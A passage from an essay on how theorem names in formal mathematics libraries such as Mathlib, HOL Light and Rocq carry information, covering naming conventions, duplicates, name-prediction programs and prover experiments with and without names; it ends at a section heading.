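The choice of namespace could in principle add mathematical information. When a theorem has several hypotheses, the contributor picks one to put before the dot, and it may be the one people consider the theorem's main subject. In practice, the prefix can also come from a software error. Mathlib had two copies of the theorem that an integer with a multiplicative inverse has absolute value 1, `Int.IsUnit.natAbs_eq` and `Int.natAbs_of_isUnit`. Dillies thought that the first name should have begun with `IsUnit`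 to allow dot notation, and that the program that translated Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 had failed to record this. If so, the first name's `Int.` prefix came from the translation.

### Left and right

If b ≤ c and multiplication on the left preserves order, then a * b ≤ a * c. An older version of Mathlib's documentation lists this theorem as `mul_le_mul_left'`. In a newer version, the same statement, with the same assumptions, is named `mul_le_mul_right`. Guan (2025), in *naming for `left` and `right`*, noticed the corresponding swap for addition in late November 2025 and traced it to pull request 30242, a proposed change to the library.

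| Statement | Older name | Newer name |
|---|---|---|
| b ≤ c → a * b ≤ a * c | `mul_le_mul_left'` | `mul_le_mul_right` |
| b ≤ c → b * a ≤ c * a | `mul_le_mul_right'` | `mul_le_mul_left` |
| b ≤ c → a + b ≤ a + c | `add_le_add_left` | `add_le_add_right` |
| b ≤ c → b + a ≤ c + a | `add_le_add_right` | `add_le_add_left` |
| a * b ≤ a * c → b ≤ c | `le_of_mul_le_mul_left'` | unchanged |
| a * b ≤ a * c ↔ b ≤ c | `mul_le_mul_iff_left` | unchanged |

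Either "left" or "right" fits the theorem in the first row, because the multiplier a is on the left and the part that changes, from b to c, is on the right. The name changed while the statement stayed the same, so the statement alone did not determine the name. For addition, the two theorems also swapped names, so an old proof that cites `add_le_add_left` now cites a different theorem. Guan thought this was a problem only for people updating old proofs.

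Even if the older name was a mistake, a reader can predict `right` only by knowing which names contributors have brought into line with Mathlib's naming rule. Mathlib's guide already stated that "left" and "right" in injectivity theorems refer to the argument that changes, and Damiano Testa explained the swap as making the order theorems follow that rule. The word adds no information for a reader who knows that the rule covers this theorem. But the last two rows of the table still follow the old habit. So does `MulLeftMono`, the assumption that multiplication on the left preserves the order, which means that `mul_le_mul_right` now depends on an assumption with "left" in its name. A reader can't work out from the inequalities which names have been changed.

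Contributors have been swapping "left" and "right" for years. Kudryashov (2020), in *inf_le_inf_left*, found that two theorems about lattices (orders in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound) used "left" in opposite senses. Carneiro suggested counting existing theorems to find the consensus, and thought it favoured using the word for the fixed argument. For injectivity theorems, Mathlib's *chore(\*): unify use of left and right for injectivity lemmas* (2020) exchanged the names `mul_left_inj` and `mul_right_inj` so that "left" and "right" referred to the changing argument. Its description mentions another pull request that used the opposite convention.

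Kudryashov (2024), in *left/right naming*, found another clash in naming. If one set is contained in another, removing the same elements from both preserves the containment. For sets, `Set.diff_subset_diff_left` and `sdiff_le_sdiff_right` both state this. Dillies told contributors to follow the theorems on multiplication and order, where he had spent a lot of time making the use of "left" and "right" consistent. By October 2025 he was swapping the two words in some of the order theorems.

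That month Liu (2025), in *left and right*, complained about not knowing whether to expect "left" or "right" in the names of theorems about adding a fixed number on the left. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that any choice would be an arbitrary convention and that newcomers would keep getting it wrong. He preferred `const_add` and `add_const`, where the position of `const` shows where the fixed argument goes. Those names would simply transcribe the statement, so nobody would need to remember a convention about sides. Dillies disliked having `const` change position between the two theorems of a pair, and thought he could still make "left" and "right" consistent.

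The order theorems were at least meant to have one convention. For cancellation, Lean has two opposite conventions at once:

| Statement | Name with `cancel_iff` | Name with `inj` |
|---|---|---|
| n + m = n + k ↔ m = k | `Nat.add_left_cancel_iff` | `Nat.add_right_inj` |
| m + n = k + n ↔ m = k | `Nat.add_right_cancel_iff` | `Nat.add_left_inj` |

Lean's guide points out that "left" and "right" have opposite meanings in `cancel_iff` and `inj` names. With `cancel_iff`, the word gives the side of the number that disappears, and with `inj`, the side of the numbers that remain. The guide's general heuristic is to name the side that is "more variable", but `Nat.left_distrib`, the law n * (m + k) = n * m + n * k, is named for the side of the fixed factor.

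Mathlib has the same double naming for multiplication. Parker (2025), in *mul_left_inj and mul_right_cancel_iff*, asked whether it was a historical quirk. Anne Baanen traced one family of names to Lean's core library in March 2017 and the other to Mathlib in September 2017, and supposed that nobody had merged them. Parker thought the names expressed different ideas, one that a function is injective and the other that a factor cancels. Aaron Liu first asked which was correct and later decided that the ideas were the same.

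Parker's distinction is the best argument that these names carry mathematical information beyond the statement. The `inj` name may lead a reader to look for facts about injective functions, while the `cancel_iff` name may lead them to simplify the equation. The statement alone doesn't suggest one approach over the other. But the names' influence is weak, and contributors don't seem to choose between them on this basis. Baanen found 231 lines in Mathlib that used the `inj` names and 25 that used the `cancel_iff` names. Kevin Buzzard attributed the difference to `exact?`, a command that searches the library for a theorem matching the goal and returns the `inj` version. Citation counts can therefore partly reflect which version a search tool returns.

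Experienced users often don't bother to learn the convention. In Kudryashov's 2020 thread, Kenny Lau said that he tried both variants whenever he needed such a theorem. In 2025, Testa described much the same method of trying `left` first, then `right` if Lean reports a mismatch. If the two words are equally likely, the choice between them carries one bit of information, and a user who doesn't know which is right makes at most one failed attempt.

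### People and old versions

Names that honour people, like HOL Light's `RIEMANN_MAPPING_THEOREM`, add the most information to their statements. Mathlib's `ZMod.wilsons_lemma` states that if p is prime, then (p − 1)! is −1 modulo p. The name isn't a reliable guide to credit, because John Wilson only conjectured the result and Lagrange published the first proof. Fermat's little theorem, which is equally famous, has the systematic name `ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one`. It states that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p − 1) is 1 modulo p.

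The choice to name a theorem after Wilson and not Fermat is human knowledge, but it doesn't help to prove anything about primes. A personal name might still help by indicating that the theorem is famous. A prover trained without human text would have to learn that words like `wilsons` mark important results, and it would see few such words among thousands of ordinary names. A prover pretrained on human text does not have to learn this from the names, so personal names are far more useful to it.

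Other names reflect the library's history. In Gerbscheid's thread, contributors noticed that `Int.ofNat_ne_zero` is about `Nat.cast`, not `Int.ofNat`. Wieser believed that many theorems had kept their old names when the standard way of turning natural numbers into integers changed. Mehta found that `Int.div_lt_div_iff_of_dvd_of_pos` exactly matched another theorem with `ediv` in place of `div`, and Jireh Loreaux suspected that this came from a time when `div` in Lean's core library meant a different kind of division. Mathlib also keeps `OrderedCommGroup.le_of_mul_le_mul_left` as a second name for a theorem that needs neither a group nor commutativity. Such names could show a reader how people have rebuilt the library, but would mislead them about what the theorems now cover.

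### Primes, copies and mistakes

A prime at the end of a name usually means only that the plain name was already taken. Lean's guide advises against primes because a user can't tell how the versions differ without looking at the statement or the documentation, and even a user who knows the difference can't tell which version has the prime. According to Mathlib's documentation on ordered monoids, the number of primes may differ between a multiplicative theorem and its additive version because the developers didn't want to change existing names.

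A primed name can also move from one theorem to another. Mathlib's *feat(algebra/order/monoid_lemmas): remove duplicates, add missing lemmas, fix inconsistencies* renamed `mul_lt_mul'''` to `left.mul_lt_mul` and made the triple-primed name an alias of another theorem. A prime may also mark no difference between two theorems. In *duplicate lemmas*, Commelin (2024) asked about `LinearMap.toMatrix_apply` and `LinearMap.toMatrix_apply'`, which looked identical. Riccardo Brasca confirmed that they matched and thought the copy was an accident.

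Jovan Gerbscheid wrote a program to find such copies. It ignores the order of a theorem's arguments and looks up each statement in a table of earlier ones. In October 2025 it reported 1,441 duplicate theorems across Mathlib and the Lean libraries beneath it. Excluding declared aliases and theorems that serve Lean's own tools left 628, of which 353 were in Mathlib alone. A later run found another 284 that differed only in which arguments a user has to supply explicitly.

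These numbers are small for a library with well over a hundred thousand theorems, but they understate how freely contributors can choose names. The program counts only statements that received two names and misses those that could just as well have had a different one. Not every pair reflects a considered choice between names, either. The program had already removed declared aliases, so many of the remaining pairs probably arose because a contributor didn't know the theorem was already in the library.

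Some of the duplicates had names that were wrong:

| Name | What the theorem is about |
|---|---|
| `Set.Subsingleton.offDiag_eq_empty` | sets with at least two elements |
| `UInt16.toFin_mod` | 8-bit numbers |
| `Nimber.bot_eq_zero` | natural numbers |
| `SemimoduleCat.hom_zsmul` | multiplication by natural numbers, not integers |

The first name describes the theorem that if a set has at most one element, then no pair of different elements can be drawn from it. The theorem Lean checked is that if a set has at least two elements, then such a pair exists. Both theorems are true, but for about three years the name was attached to the wrong one. Measured by entropy, the name is highly informative because no reader would have predicted it, and most of what it conveys is that somebody made a mistake. Lau (2025), in *Let's catch typos!*, reported a simpler mistake, `tuml` for `tmul`, the word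 for a product of tensors.

### What names leave out

Names also lose information. They have no brackets, and without variables they can't show when the same variable appears twice. Lean's *Library Style Guidelines* noted both problems in the Lean 2 era, using the same example as Mathlib's current guide, a + b − b = a. Lean's current standard library uses both competing patterns for that theorem, in `Nat.add_sub_self_right` and `Nat.add_sub_cancel`.

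Missing brackets caused much of the trouble with cancellation in 2024. Thomas Murrills pointed out that `mul_div` could mean either (\_ \* \_) / \_ or \_ \* (\_ / \_). These were the names for groups before the change, next to the scheme that van Doorn proposed and Dillies then adopted in his pull request:

| Statement | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| (a * b) / a = b | `mul_div_cancel'''` | `mul_div_cancel_left` |
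| (a * b) / b = a | `mul_div_cancel''` | `mul_div_cancel_right` |
| a * (b / a) = b | `mul_div_cancel'_right` | `mul_div_cancel` |
| (a / b) * b = a | `div_mul_cancel'` | `div_mul_cancel` |

The old names are almost useless for telling the first two theorems apart. The new ones are easier to remember, but a user still has to know that `mul_div_cancel` without a suffix means the version where division comes first.

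Names omit assumptions too. In Parker's thread, Buzzard noted that the two cancellation theorems for multiplying natural numbers differ slightly, because one assumes a ≠ 0 and the other 0 < a. These conditions are equivalent for natural numbers, but a proof has to supply the right one, and neither name shows which one that is. The omission is larger in `Left.mul_lt_mul`, `Right.mul_lt_mul` and `mul_lt_mul_of_lt_of_lt`. All three have the hypotheses a < b and c < d and the conclusion a * c < b * d, but they differ in whether multiplication must strictly preserve the order on the left, on the right or on both sides. Contributors recorded part of this difference in the namespace, but most names omit the background assumptions and the type of the objects entirely.

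A prover with only the names could therefore not reconstruct the library. Before the 2024 change, the names of six cancellation theorems began with `mul_div_cancel`, three for groups and three for groups with a zero added. Someone who knew only that beginning needed up to 2.6 more bits to identify one theorem. Carneiro didn't consider this a serious flaw. He would read `a * (b / a)` as "mul div cancel", type that much, and pick the right theorem from the editor's list. He didn't mind how the names ended, even with primes, as long as related theorems began the same way. If each had a distinctive name, he would have to understand the naming logic before he could find anything.

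## Can a program predict the human name from the statement?

A researcher can measure how much information human choices add to theorem names across a library by hiding each name, giving a program the statement, and comparing the program's guess with the name people chose. Examples of such choices are easier to collect, but they don't show the overall amount. If the program knows the naming rules and guesses every name correctly, the names add no information. If it misses some, the misses set only an upper limit on the added information, because a miss may reflect a judgement about mathematics, an inconsistency in the library or a weak program.

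### Naming a theorem after its neighbours

Aspinall and Kaliszyk seem to have written the first program that predicts a theorem's name from its statement, for HOL Light. It relies on theorems with similar statements having similar names, and works in five steps.

1. Break the statement into features. These are its constants and types, its subterms, and its patterns, which are subterms with the constants' names left blank. Associativity has the same pattern for addition as for multiplication.
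2. Give each feature a weight that depends on how rare it is. The statement of `ADD_ASSOC`, m + (n + p) = (m + n) + p, has 46 features. The complete equation has a weight of 7.82, while the equals sign has 0.23, because equations are everywhere.
3. Find the theorems whose statements are nearest. Nearness is the square root of the sum of w² over the shared features, where w is a feature's weight.
4. Score the words in those theorems' names, which the paper calls stems. Each neighbour gives every stem in its name a score equal to its nearness divided by the number of stems in the name.
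5. Put the best stems in order, using their average positions in the neighbours' names.

For `ADD_ASSOC`, the neighbours include these:

| Neighbour | Statement | Nearness |
|---|---|---|
| `MULT_ASSOC` | a * (b * c) = (a * b) * c | 553 |
| `ADD_AC_1` | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) | 264 |
| `EXP_MULT` | a^(b * c) = (a^b)^c | 247 |
| `REAL_MUL_ASSOC` | associativity of multiplication for real numbers | 246 |

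The two best stems are `ADD` and `ASSOC`, and `ASSOC` belongs at the end, so the program's first suggestion is `ADD_ASSOC`. Its next suggestions include `AC_ADD_ASSOC` and `NUM_ADD_ASSOC`, which would also have been reasonable names. The table also has one multiplication theorem named with `MULT` and another with `MUL`, so a program that had to name one after the other would choose the wrong abbreviation.

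This method can't suggest a stem that wasn't in its training data, which is a problem when a theorem is about a new constant. Aspinall and Kaliszyk therefore tried replacing constants with numbered placeholders, so that `DIV_EQ_0` becomes `C0_EQ_C3` and the program can reuse the form of the name with other constants.

The program tried to predict the name of each of 2,298 theorems from HOL Light's core library after learning from the names and statements of all the others. The best of its ten versions used placeholders in both names and statements, ignored capitalization, and allowed for HOL Light's practice of not repeating a type in a name.

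| Result | Simplest version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Human name was the first suggestion | 118 | 273 |
| Human name was in places 2 to 10 | 533 | 501 |
| A suggestion had the right stems in the wrong order | 180 | 291 |
| All the right stems, but not correctly combined | 911 | 757 |
| Some of the right stems | 516 | 459 |
| Nothing right | 40 | 17 |

The best version of the program had the human name among its first ten suggestions for 774 theorems, or 34%. For another 1,048, it found every stem in the name but didn't put them together correctly. So in 79% of cases, the human name used only stems that the program had found in the names of similar theorems, and people had contributed only the choice and order of the stems.

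In the remaining 21%, at least one word was missing from the program's suggestions. The complete failures included historical names. For `EXCLUDED_MIDDLE`, the program proposed `DISJ_THM`, which is a fair description, since the theorem is the disjunction "p or not p". For `INFINITY_AX`, the axiom of infinity, it proposed `ONTO_ONE`, which also fits, since HOL Light's version of the axiom is about a function that is one-to-one but not onto. No program could get the traditional names from these statements, so these failures do show human knowledge. But the best version failed completely on only 17 theorems.

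### The same result in bits

The counts also give a rough estimate of how much information the name adds. Suppose a sender has to convey a hidden name to someone who has the statement, the rest of the library and a copy of the program. If the name is on the program's list, the sender only has to give its position, and otherwise has to spell it out. The most efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a case of probability p.

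| Where the human name was | Theorems | Share | Bits to identify the case | Bits for the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 273 | 11.9% | 3.1 | 0 |
| Places 2 to 10 | 501 | 21.8% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Not on the list | 1,524 | 66.3% | 0.6 | (spelled out) |

The average is 0.119 × 3.1 + 0.218 × (2.2 + 3.2) + 0.663 × 0.6, or about 1.9 bits a name. Even a correct first guess takes 3.1 bits to signal, because the receiver doesn't know in advance that it is right.

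The sender must also spell out the two thirds of names that the program misses. If a missed name takes c bits on average, the total is about 1.9 + 0.66c bits a name. The value of c is a guess, but some cases are easy to calculate. Suppose a name has three stems, all of them in the program's list of 14 suggestions, the number that Aspinall and Kaliszyk print for `ADD_ASSOC`. Choosing the three in the right order takes log₂(14 × 13 × 12), or about 11 bits. Spelling out a five-letter stem that the program didn't suggest takes about 24 bits. If c is 20, the total is about 15 bits a name. Spelling out `ADD_ASSOC` one character at a time, without the program, would take about 43 bits.

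The 1.9 bits mean little without the second term. The simplest version of the program uses only 1.8 bits at this stage, even though its guesses are worse, because more of its names are misses, which take few bits here. With c at 20, its total is about 16 bits, slightly more than the best version's.

The total is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. When the sender uses a program's probabilities instead of the true ones, the average cost is

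H(name | statement, rules) + penalty,

where the penalty is zero if the program's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. (Here the receiver also has the rest of the library, from which the program learned the rules.) For example, the choice between `MUL` and `MULT` is worth only 0.47 bits if contributors prefer `MUL` nine times in ten, but a program that considers both equally likely would charge a full bit. The difference comes from the program's ignorance, not from the name. A better program lowers the penalty but can't bring the cost below the entropy. Nobody can read off from the total how much of it is penalty, so 15 bits is compatible with a true figure of 14 or of 2.

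Aspinall and Kaliszyk also found that, for 1,064 theorems, at least one of their ten versions had the human name in its first ten suggestions. Combining the versions doesn't lower the bound by much, if at all, because the sender would also need up to 3.3 bits to say which version to use.

### How much of the cost is the program's fault?

A neural network for Rocq provides some evidence about the size of the penalty. Nie, Palmskog and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms*, trained the network, Roosterize, on MathComp and three related projects, whose developers follow the naming conventions strictly. They started with 15,005 theorems and removed the quarter with the most deeply nested statements, which left 11,266. They used 8,861 of these for training, 1,085 for tuning and 1,320 for testing.

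Roosterize can read a statement in three forms:

- the text as the user typed it
- the syntax tree that Rocq builds from the text
- the kernel tree, in which Rocq has added everything the user left implicit and replaced symbols with the full names of constants

In one theorem about formal languages, for example, the kernel tree has `Coq.ssr.ssrbool.eq_mem` where the user typed `=i`. The network converts its input into lists of numbers and writes a name piece by piece. The pieces are smaller than words because MathComp's names are compressed. For instance, `extprod_mulgA` splits into `extprod`, `_`, `mul`, `g` and `A`.

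At each step the network can output a piece from its fixed vocabulary or copy one from the statement. Nie and colleagues added this copy mechanism because many pieces occur in only one file and so may not appear in the training data. The table shows how often the system reproduced the human name character for character.

| Version | First suggestion | First five suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Text and kernel tree, with copying | 9.6% | 18.0% |
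| Text and kernel tree, without copying | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Text only, with copying | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Lookup of similar theorems | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Copying increased exact matches about tenfold. Some of this gain comes from the limits of the fixed vocabulary, but it is also good evidence that theorem names reuse the names of constants. The kernel tree helps for the same reason, since it contains the word `eq_mem` where the text has only a symbol. If the constants had opaque names, copying would have been useless and the human names would have been far harder to predict.

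Much of the shortfall behind the 9.6% success rate is due to the network, so the rate is weaker evidence than it sounds that names contain a lot that statements do not. Kernel trees are long, about 2,056 pieces on average, and Nie and colleagues cut them to 165 by removing file locations, directory prefixes and redundant nesting. In their slides on the same experiments, a network that read only the shortened trees got 5.0% of names right on its first try, compared with 2.2% when it read the full trees. The full tree contains everything in the shortened one, so the extra misses came from the network's failure to find what it needed, not from information missing from the statement.

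More training data helped as well. When Nie and colleagues trained Roosterize on 20 projects instead of four, the share of the same 1,320 theorems for which its first suggestion matched the human name rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. The share with a match among the first five suggestions rose from 18.0% to 20.6%.

The test was also harder than Aspinall and Kaliszyk's. Nie and colleagues kept all the theorems of a file together, so the system had no access to the names of a test theorem's neighbours in the same file. In the HOL Light test, the program had every name in the library except one. Contributors consider nearby theorems when they choose names, so a program without access to those theorems lacks some of the information that determines the name. However, the MathComp result leaves out the most complicated quarter of the statements, which would presumably have been harder.

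### When the program's name is better

Some misses happen because a person chose a poor name. Nie and colleagues give the example of a theorem named `mg_eq_proof`, whose conclusion contains `nerode`. They consider `mg_eq_nerode` more suitable, because MathComp's names normally describe the statement and the word "proof" doesn't. Their slides give `mg_eq_nerode` as Roosterize's suggestion, which an exact-match test counts as a failure.

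For a broader check, Nie and colleagues ran Roosterize on the PCM library, a Rocq project outside the training data that follows MathComp's conventions to some extent. Of its 690 theorem names, the first suggestion matched 36. The library's maintainer then spent a day looking at the others and commented on 150 of them. He judged 20% of the suggestions he inspected to be good, and more than half of those to be very good. These are some of his verdicts:

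| Human name | Roosterize's name | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|
| `supp_kfilt` | `supp_kfilter` | better, since the short form takes effort to read |
| `trans` | `ord_trans` | better, since the prefix is useful |
| `sorted_oleq` | `ord_sorted` | worse, since the conclusion should have priority |
| `kfilter_predI` | `eq_kfilter` | worse, since it is too generic |

In the first row, the constant in the statement is `kfilter`, but the human name omits the last two letters. A reader can't predict this omission, so it raises the entropy, but it reveals only that the person who named the theorem preferred short names. In the third row, the human name follows the rule and the network's name doesn't. A count of exact matches records both rows as mismatches, without distinguishing them.

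Local naming habits account for some of the misses on unfamiliar libraries. Nie and colleagues also applied Roosterize to infotheo, a library on information theory, and scored how similar its suggestions were to the human names from 0 to 100. On this scale, `card_dvd` scores 52.7 against `card_Syl_dvd`. The average for infotheo was 33.9, and it rose to 37.4 after the network trained on 580 of infotheo's own theorems. Much of what the network learned from them was presumably infotheo's version of the naming rules.

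The Lean community's first reaction was disappointment. Johan Commelin hoped that such a tool could correct Mathlib's names automatically, but found a 10% success rate "a bit sad" (*auto-generating names for declarations*, 2020). Karl Palmskog, one of Roosterize's developers, replied that MathComp names can have eight or nine components and that a single wrong character counts as a miss. He thought it more useful to ask how many suggestions were reasonable, and put the figure for the PCM library at around 24%. Counting the 36 exact matches and a fifth of the other suggestions as reasonable gives that figure, if the names the maintainer commented on were typical.

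Rob Lewis suggested using the program to find existing names that are obviously wrong, and Commelin offered `mul_lt_mul''''` as a candidate. Palmskog agreed that the network could score how well each name conforms to the names in the training data. Such a score would also be a better basis for an estimate in bits than lists of guesses, because a network of this kind assigns some probability q to every possible name. The human name then takes −log₂ q bits to specify, and no name has to count as a miss.

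### Models that have read human mathematics

The best published score for Lean among these experiments comes from a pretrained model. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean and do several related tasks, including naming a theorem from its statement, for which it had about 32,000 examples. They tested its naming on 2,807 theorems that contributors added to Mathlib over five weeks during the project. The model's first guess exactly matched the human name for 20.1% of them. The human name was among its first ten guesses for 26.7% and among its first 16 for 30.0%.

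| Test | Theorems | First guess right | Right within a longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspinall and Kaliszyk, HOL Light | 2,298 | 11.9% | 33.7% (ten guesses) |
| Nie and colleagues, MathComp | 1,320 | 9.6% | 18.0% (five guesses) |
| Nie and colleagues, PCM library | 690 | 5.2% | |
| Han and colleagues, new Mathlib theorems | about 2,800 | 20.1% | 26.7% (ten guesses) |

The rows don't rank the methods, because they differ in library, in how much the program could see and in how long the names are. Many of Mathlib's new theorems were a severe test because they were about concepts that contributors had defined only after the training data ended. But many were also routine facts about new definitions, which made their names easier to predict. A typical success was `fderiv_inner_clm_apply`, which states the result of applying the function `fderiv_inner_clm`.

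Han and colleagues describe the wrong guesses as mostly reasonable and close to the human names. For an equivalence named `filter.tendsto_lift'`, the model predicted `filter.tendsto_lift'_iff`. The naming rules allow either, so the person who named it had a real choice, though one that needed little thought. For `ordnode.find_min'_dual`, one of the model's guesses was `ordinal.dual_find_min'`. The type `ordnode` was not in the training data, and the model used the prefix of a type that was, even though `ordnode` appeared in the statement. A copy mechanism like Roosterize's might have avoided this error.

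Han and colleagues' model had 837 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one would very likely predict more names. But a higher score wouldn't settle whether names leak human knowledge, because the model was trained on general web text, mathematical papers and questions from a mathematics forum before it was trained on Lean. Han and colleagues suspect that it picked up connections from those sources, since Lean's theorem names consist of coded mathematical phrases. Its success rate therefore measures how predictable a name is given the statement, the naming rules and a great deal of human writing. A strong enough pretrained model could probably guess `wilsons_lemma` from the formula for (p − 1)!, but the name would still add human knowledge for a prover trained only on formal mathematics.

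The older programs are closer to that prover. Aspinall and Kaliszyk's program learned from HOL Light alone. Nie and colleagues started their network from random weights, so it had no prior information about what `mul` meant. Their figures are therefore upper bounds for a reader without human text, though rather loose ones. A tight bound would need a large modern network trained only on a formal library.

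### Naming by rule, and by language model

Arnez's rule-based program matched only 5.8% of Lean's names exactly. It doesn't learn from examples, so it misses any pattern its author left out. Bhavik Mehta noticed that it lacked the usual words for basic properties of relations. For `Setoid.symm`, the theorem that an equivalence relation is symmetric, it generated `equiv_of_equiv`, and for `Setoid.trans` it generated `equiv_of_equiv_of_equiv`. Adding a few more patterns would fix these cases.

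Mathlib's contributors would like such a tool, but no program can predict names perfectly from their conventions, because some are unsettled and others aren't always followed. In *linter to generalize theorems* (Lang, 2025), a student asked for thesis ideas, and Michael Rothgang proposed a program that suggests theorem names. He warned that it would be hard to make it useful, because the conventions are long, Mathlib contains almost every corner case, and judging whether a name is bad takes some familiarity with the library. By December they still had no checker. Loreaux (2025), in *naming convention linter*, proposed starting with a very simple one that would check only capitals and underscores in definition names. He thought the biggest obstacle to anything more ambitious was the unsettled dispute over dot notation. Damiano Testa then found over 400 definitions with underscores, which the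 convention forbids, though Rothgang considered 34 of them legitimate.

Language models have also started to use the conventions in both directions, from statement to name and from name to statement. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that looks for simple theorems missing from Mathlib. Its prompt gives a language model one Mathlib file, asks for at least 100 missing theorems, and suggests guessing them from the names of existing ones or by analogy. Guessing from names works only if names follow statements closely enough that a missing name indicates a missing theorem. The model could also find the analogies in the statements, so the prompt doesn't show that the model needs the names.

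*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) uses a language model agent to tidy Lean files and name theorems from their statements. The agent is instructed to leave every theorem statement unchanged and replace improvised names with ones that follow Mathlib's convention. The instructions forbid creative names and describe the convention as critical for finding theorems later. They don't show that the agent follows them well, but if it does, people have contributed the rules and a few examples such as `add_comm`, and nobody has made a judgement about the particular theorem.

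## Do provers prove more when they can read names?

A prover can benefit from a redundant name such as `add_comm` and gain nothing from an informative one such as `wilsons_lemma`. The direct way to measure whether names help is to hide them from a prover and count the theorems it still proves. The effect ranges from a large drop in that count to a slight rise, depending largely on which names the researchers hid and whether the prover was trained on human text.

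### Adding names to provers that had none

Some early machine-learning provers for Rocq could hardly tell one constant from another. ASTactic, for example, turned each goal into a tree and kept the tree's shape but discarded the names in it. Its developers were concerned that uninformative variable names such as `x` would make the prover worse. Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022), in *Passport*, put the names back in three forms:

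- Tags. Each name that occurs at least 200 times in the training data gets its own tag, and rarer names get only a marker for their kind.
- Word pieces. A small network reads the parts of a name, so that `posnatMult` becomes `pos`, `nat` and `Mult`.
- Paths. The prover sees which directory, file and module a definition comes from, as in `Coq.Init.Logic`.

They distinguished three kinds of name: global definitions (functions, types and theorems), constructors (the basic ways to build an object of a given type) and local variables. They trained the provers on 57,719 theorems from 97 Rocq projects and tested them on 10,782 theorems from 26 other projects, allowing ten minutes per theorem.

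Names helped all three provers that Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tried. A version of ASTactic, the best of the three without names, proved 304 more theorems, a gain of 29%. The other two gained 14% and 33%. Further tests on one of the provers show where the gain came from:

| What the prover received | Increase in theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Tags for local variables | 0.5% |
| Tags for constructors | 8% |
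| Tags for global definitions | 16% |
| Tags for all three kinds | 33% |
| Word pieces, on top of all three kinds | 7% |
| Paths, on top of all three kinds | 12.6% |

The starting point differs between rows, so the figures don't combine into a total.

The largest gain came from tags, which record only that two occurrences refer to the same thing and don't contain the text of its name. If someone renamed `exist` to `c1` throughout the library, the prover would receive the same tag and prove the same theorems. So most of Passport's improvement is evidence that a prover needs to identify which constants a goal contains, not that it needs readable names for them.

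Word pieces and paths do depend on the text. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues illustrate word pieces with two theorems about adding the same number to both sides of an equation, one for real numbers and one for natural numbers. The theorems use the constants `Rplus` and `plus`, and the shared piece could lead a prover to reuse the first proof for the second. But this proof relies on `f_equal`, the fact that any function gives equal results on equal inputs. It would work for any function, so a prover could learn it from the shape of the goal. Word pieces made results worse when the prover received only constructors or only global definitions. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues suspect that the prover overfit, learning accidents of its training data.

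The example for paths is more convincing. The constants for "and", "not" and "if and only if" are all in `Coq.Init.Logic`, and Rocq's `intuition` command is good at goals made of such connectives. A prover that sees the path can learn to try `intuition` when a goal contains many constants from that file. People decided which definitions belong together in a file, so paths are themselves a source of human knowledge. A developer who gives every theorem an opaque name but keeps the file structure would keep this source.

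Variable names seem to matter least. When Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained one model 20 times with identical code and data, it proved between 1,256 and 1,294 theorems each time, with an average of 1,279. The 0.5% gain from tagging variables is within that variation. Some variable names, such as `hd` and `tl` for the head and tail of a list, have a regular meaning, and they may help more in combination with other names.

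Passport doesn't separate theorem names from the names of constants, because both count as global definitions. Goals consist mainly of constants, so their names presumably account for most of the gain. But a Rocq goal can also contain a theorem name. In one of the paper's examples, each number comes with a proof that it is positive, so the goal for a product contains the theorem `mult_gt_0`.

### The same network with and without names

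The comparison is cleaner if the prover's input already identifies each constant, so that names add only their text. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) presents such a prover for Rocq. Its input is Blaauwbroek's graph of Rocq's mathematics, which has no variable names. Each definition is a node and each mention of it is a link to that node, so the graph identifies everything without names.

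During training, the network learns an embedding for each definition, a list of 128 numbers that represents it. For a definition it has never seen, the network computes an embedding from the definition's graph and the embeddings of the definitions it mentions. It treats theorems the same way, using the statement and ignoring the proof.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained two versions of their network from scratch on Rocq, with no pretraining on English. The anonymous version takes only the graph as input, while the named version also takes full names such as `Coq.Init.Logic.and`. The test theorems came from a sample of 2,000 in packages not used for training, and the prover had ten minutes for each on a single processor.

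| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | 26.1% |
| Named | 24.1% |
| Random embeddings for new definitions | 17.5% |

Access to the contents of new definitions raised the success rate by almost nine percentage points, but adding their names lowered it by two. On one package of 309 theorems, the version with names proved 268 and the version without names proved 267.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues wonder whether names made part of the training too easy. During training, the network computes embeddings for definitions whose embeddings it has already learned. If the input includes the name, the network may learn to associate the name with the embedding and rely less on the definition. That shortcut would fail on a new package full of unfamiliar names. Naming habits also vary between projects, as Roosterize's results on unfamiliar libraries suggested, so what the network learned about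 names in one package might cause errors in another. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The two-point difference is uncertain because Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained only one model of each version and had trouble keeping the training stable. The anonymous model scored 26.7% after two days of training and 26.1% after twenty, which gives some idea of the noise in these scores. The comparison is weak evidence that names do harm, but decent evidence that they didn't greatly help a prover that could already read the definitions.

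Names did help in one experiment, where Blaauwbroek and colleagues had the network compute every embedding from scratch, even for definitions it was trained on. The named version did as well as before, but the anonymous version did worse, probably because some definitions have exactly the same shape. For example, `true` and `false` are each just one of the two values of their type, so without names the network computes the same embedding for both. It then can't distinguish "and" from "or" either, because swapping `true` and `false` turns one operation into the other.

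Opaque names for the two values, such as `c1` and `c2`, would also break this tie, so the benefit comes from the names being different, not from their meaning. In the normal version of the prover, the embeddings learned during training already distinguish `true` from `false`, because proofs use them differently.

Of the provers in these experiments, Graph2Tac is the closest to the kind that motivates the worry about leakage, one that learns only from formal mathematics. But its named version reads the names of both theorems and constants. The two kinds of names could have had opposite effects, and the overall score would not show it.

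### Arithmetic with scrambled names

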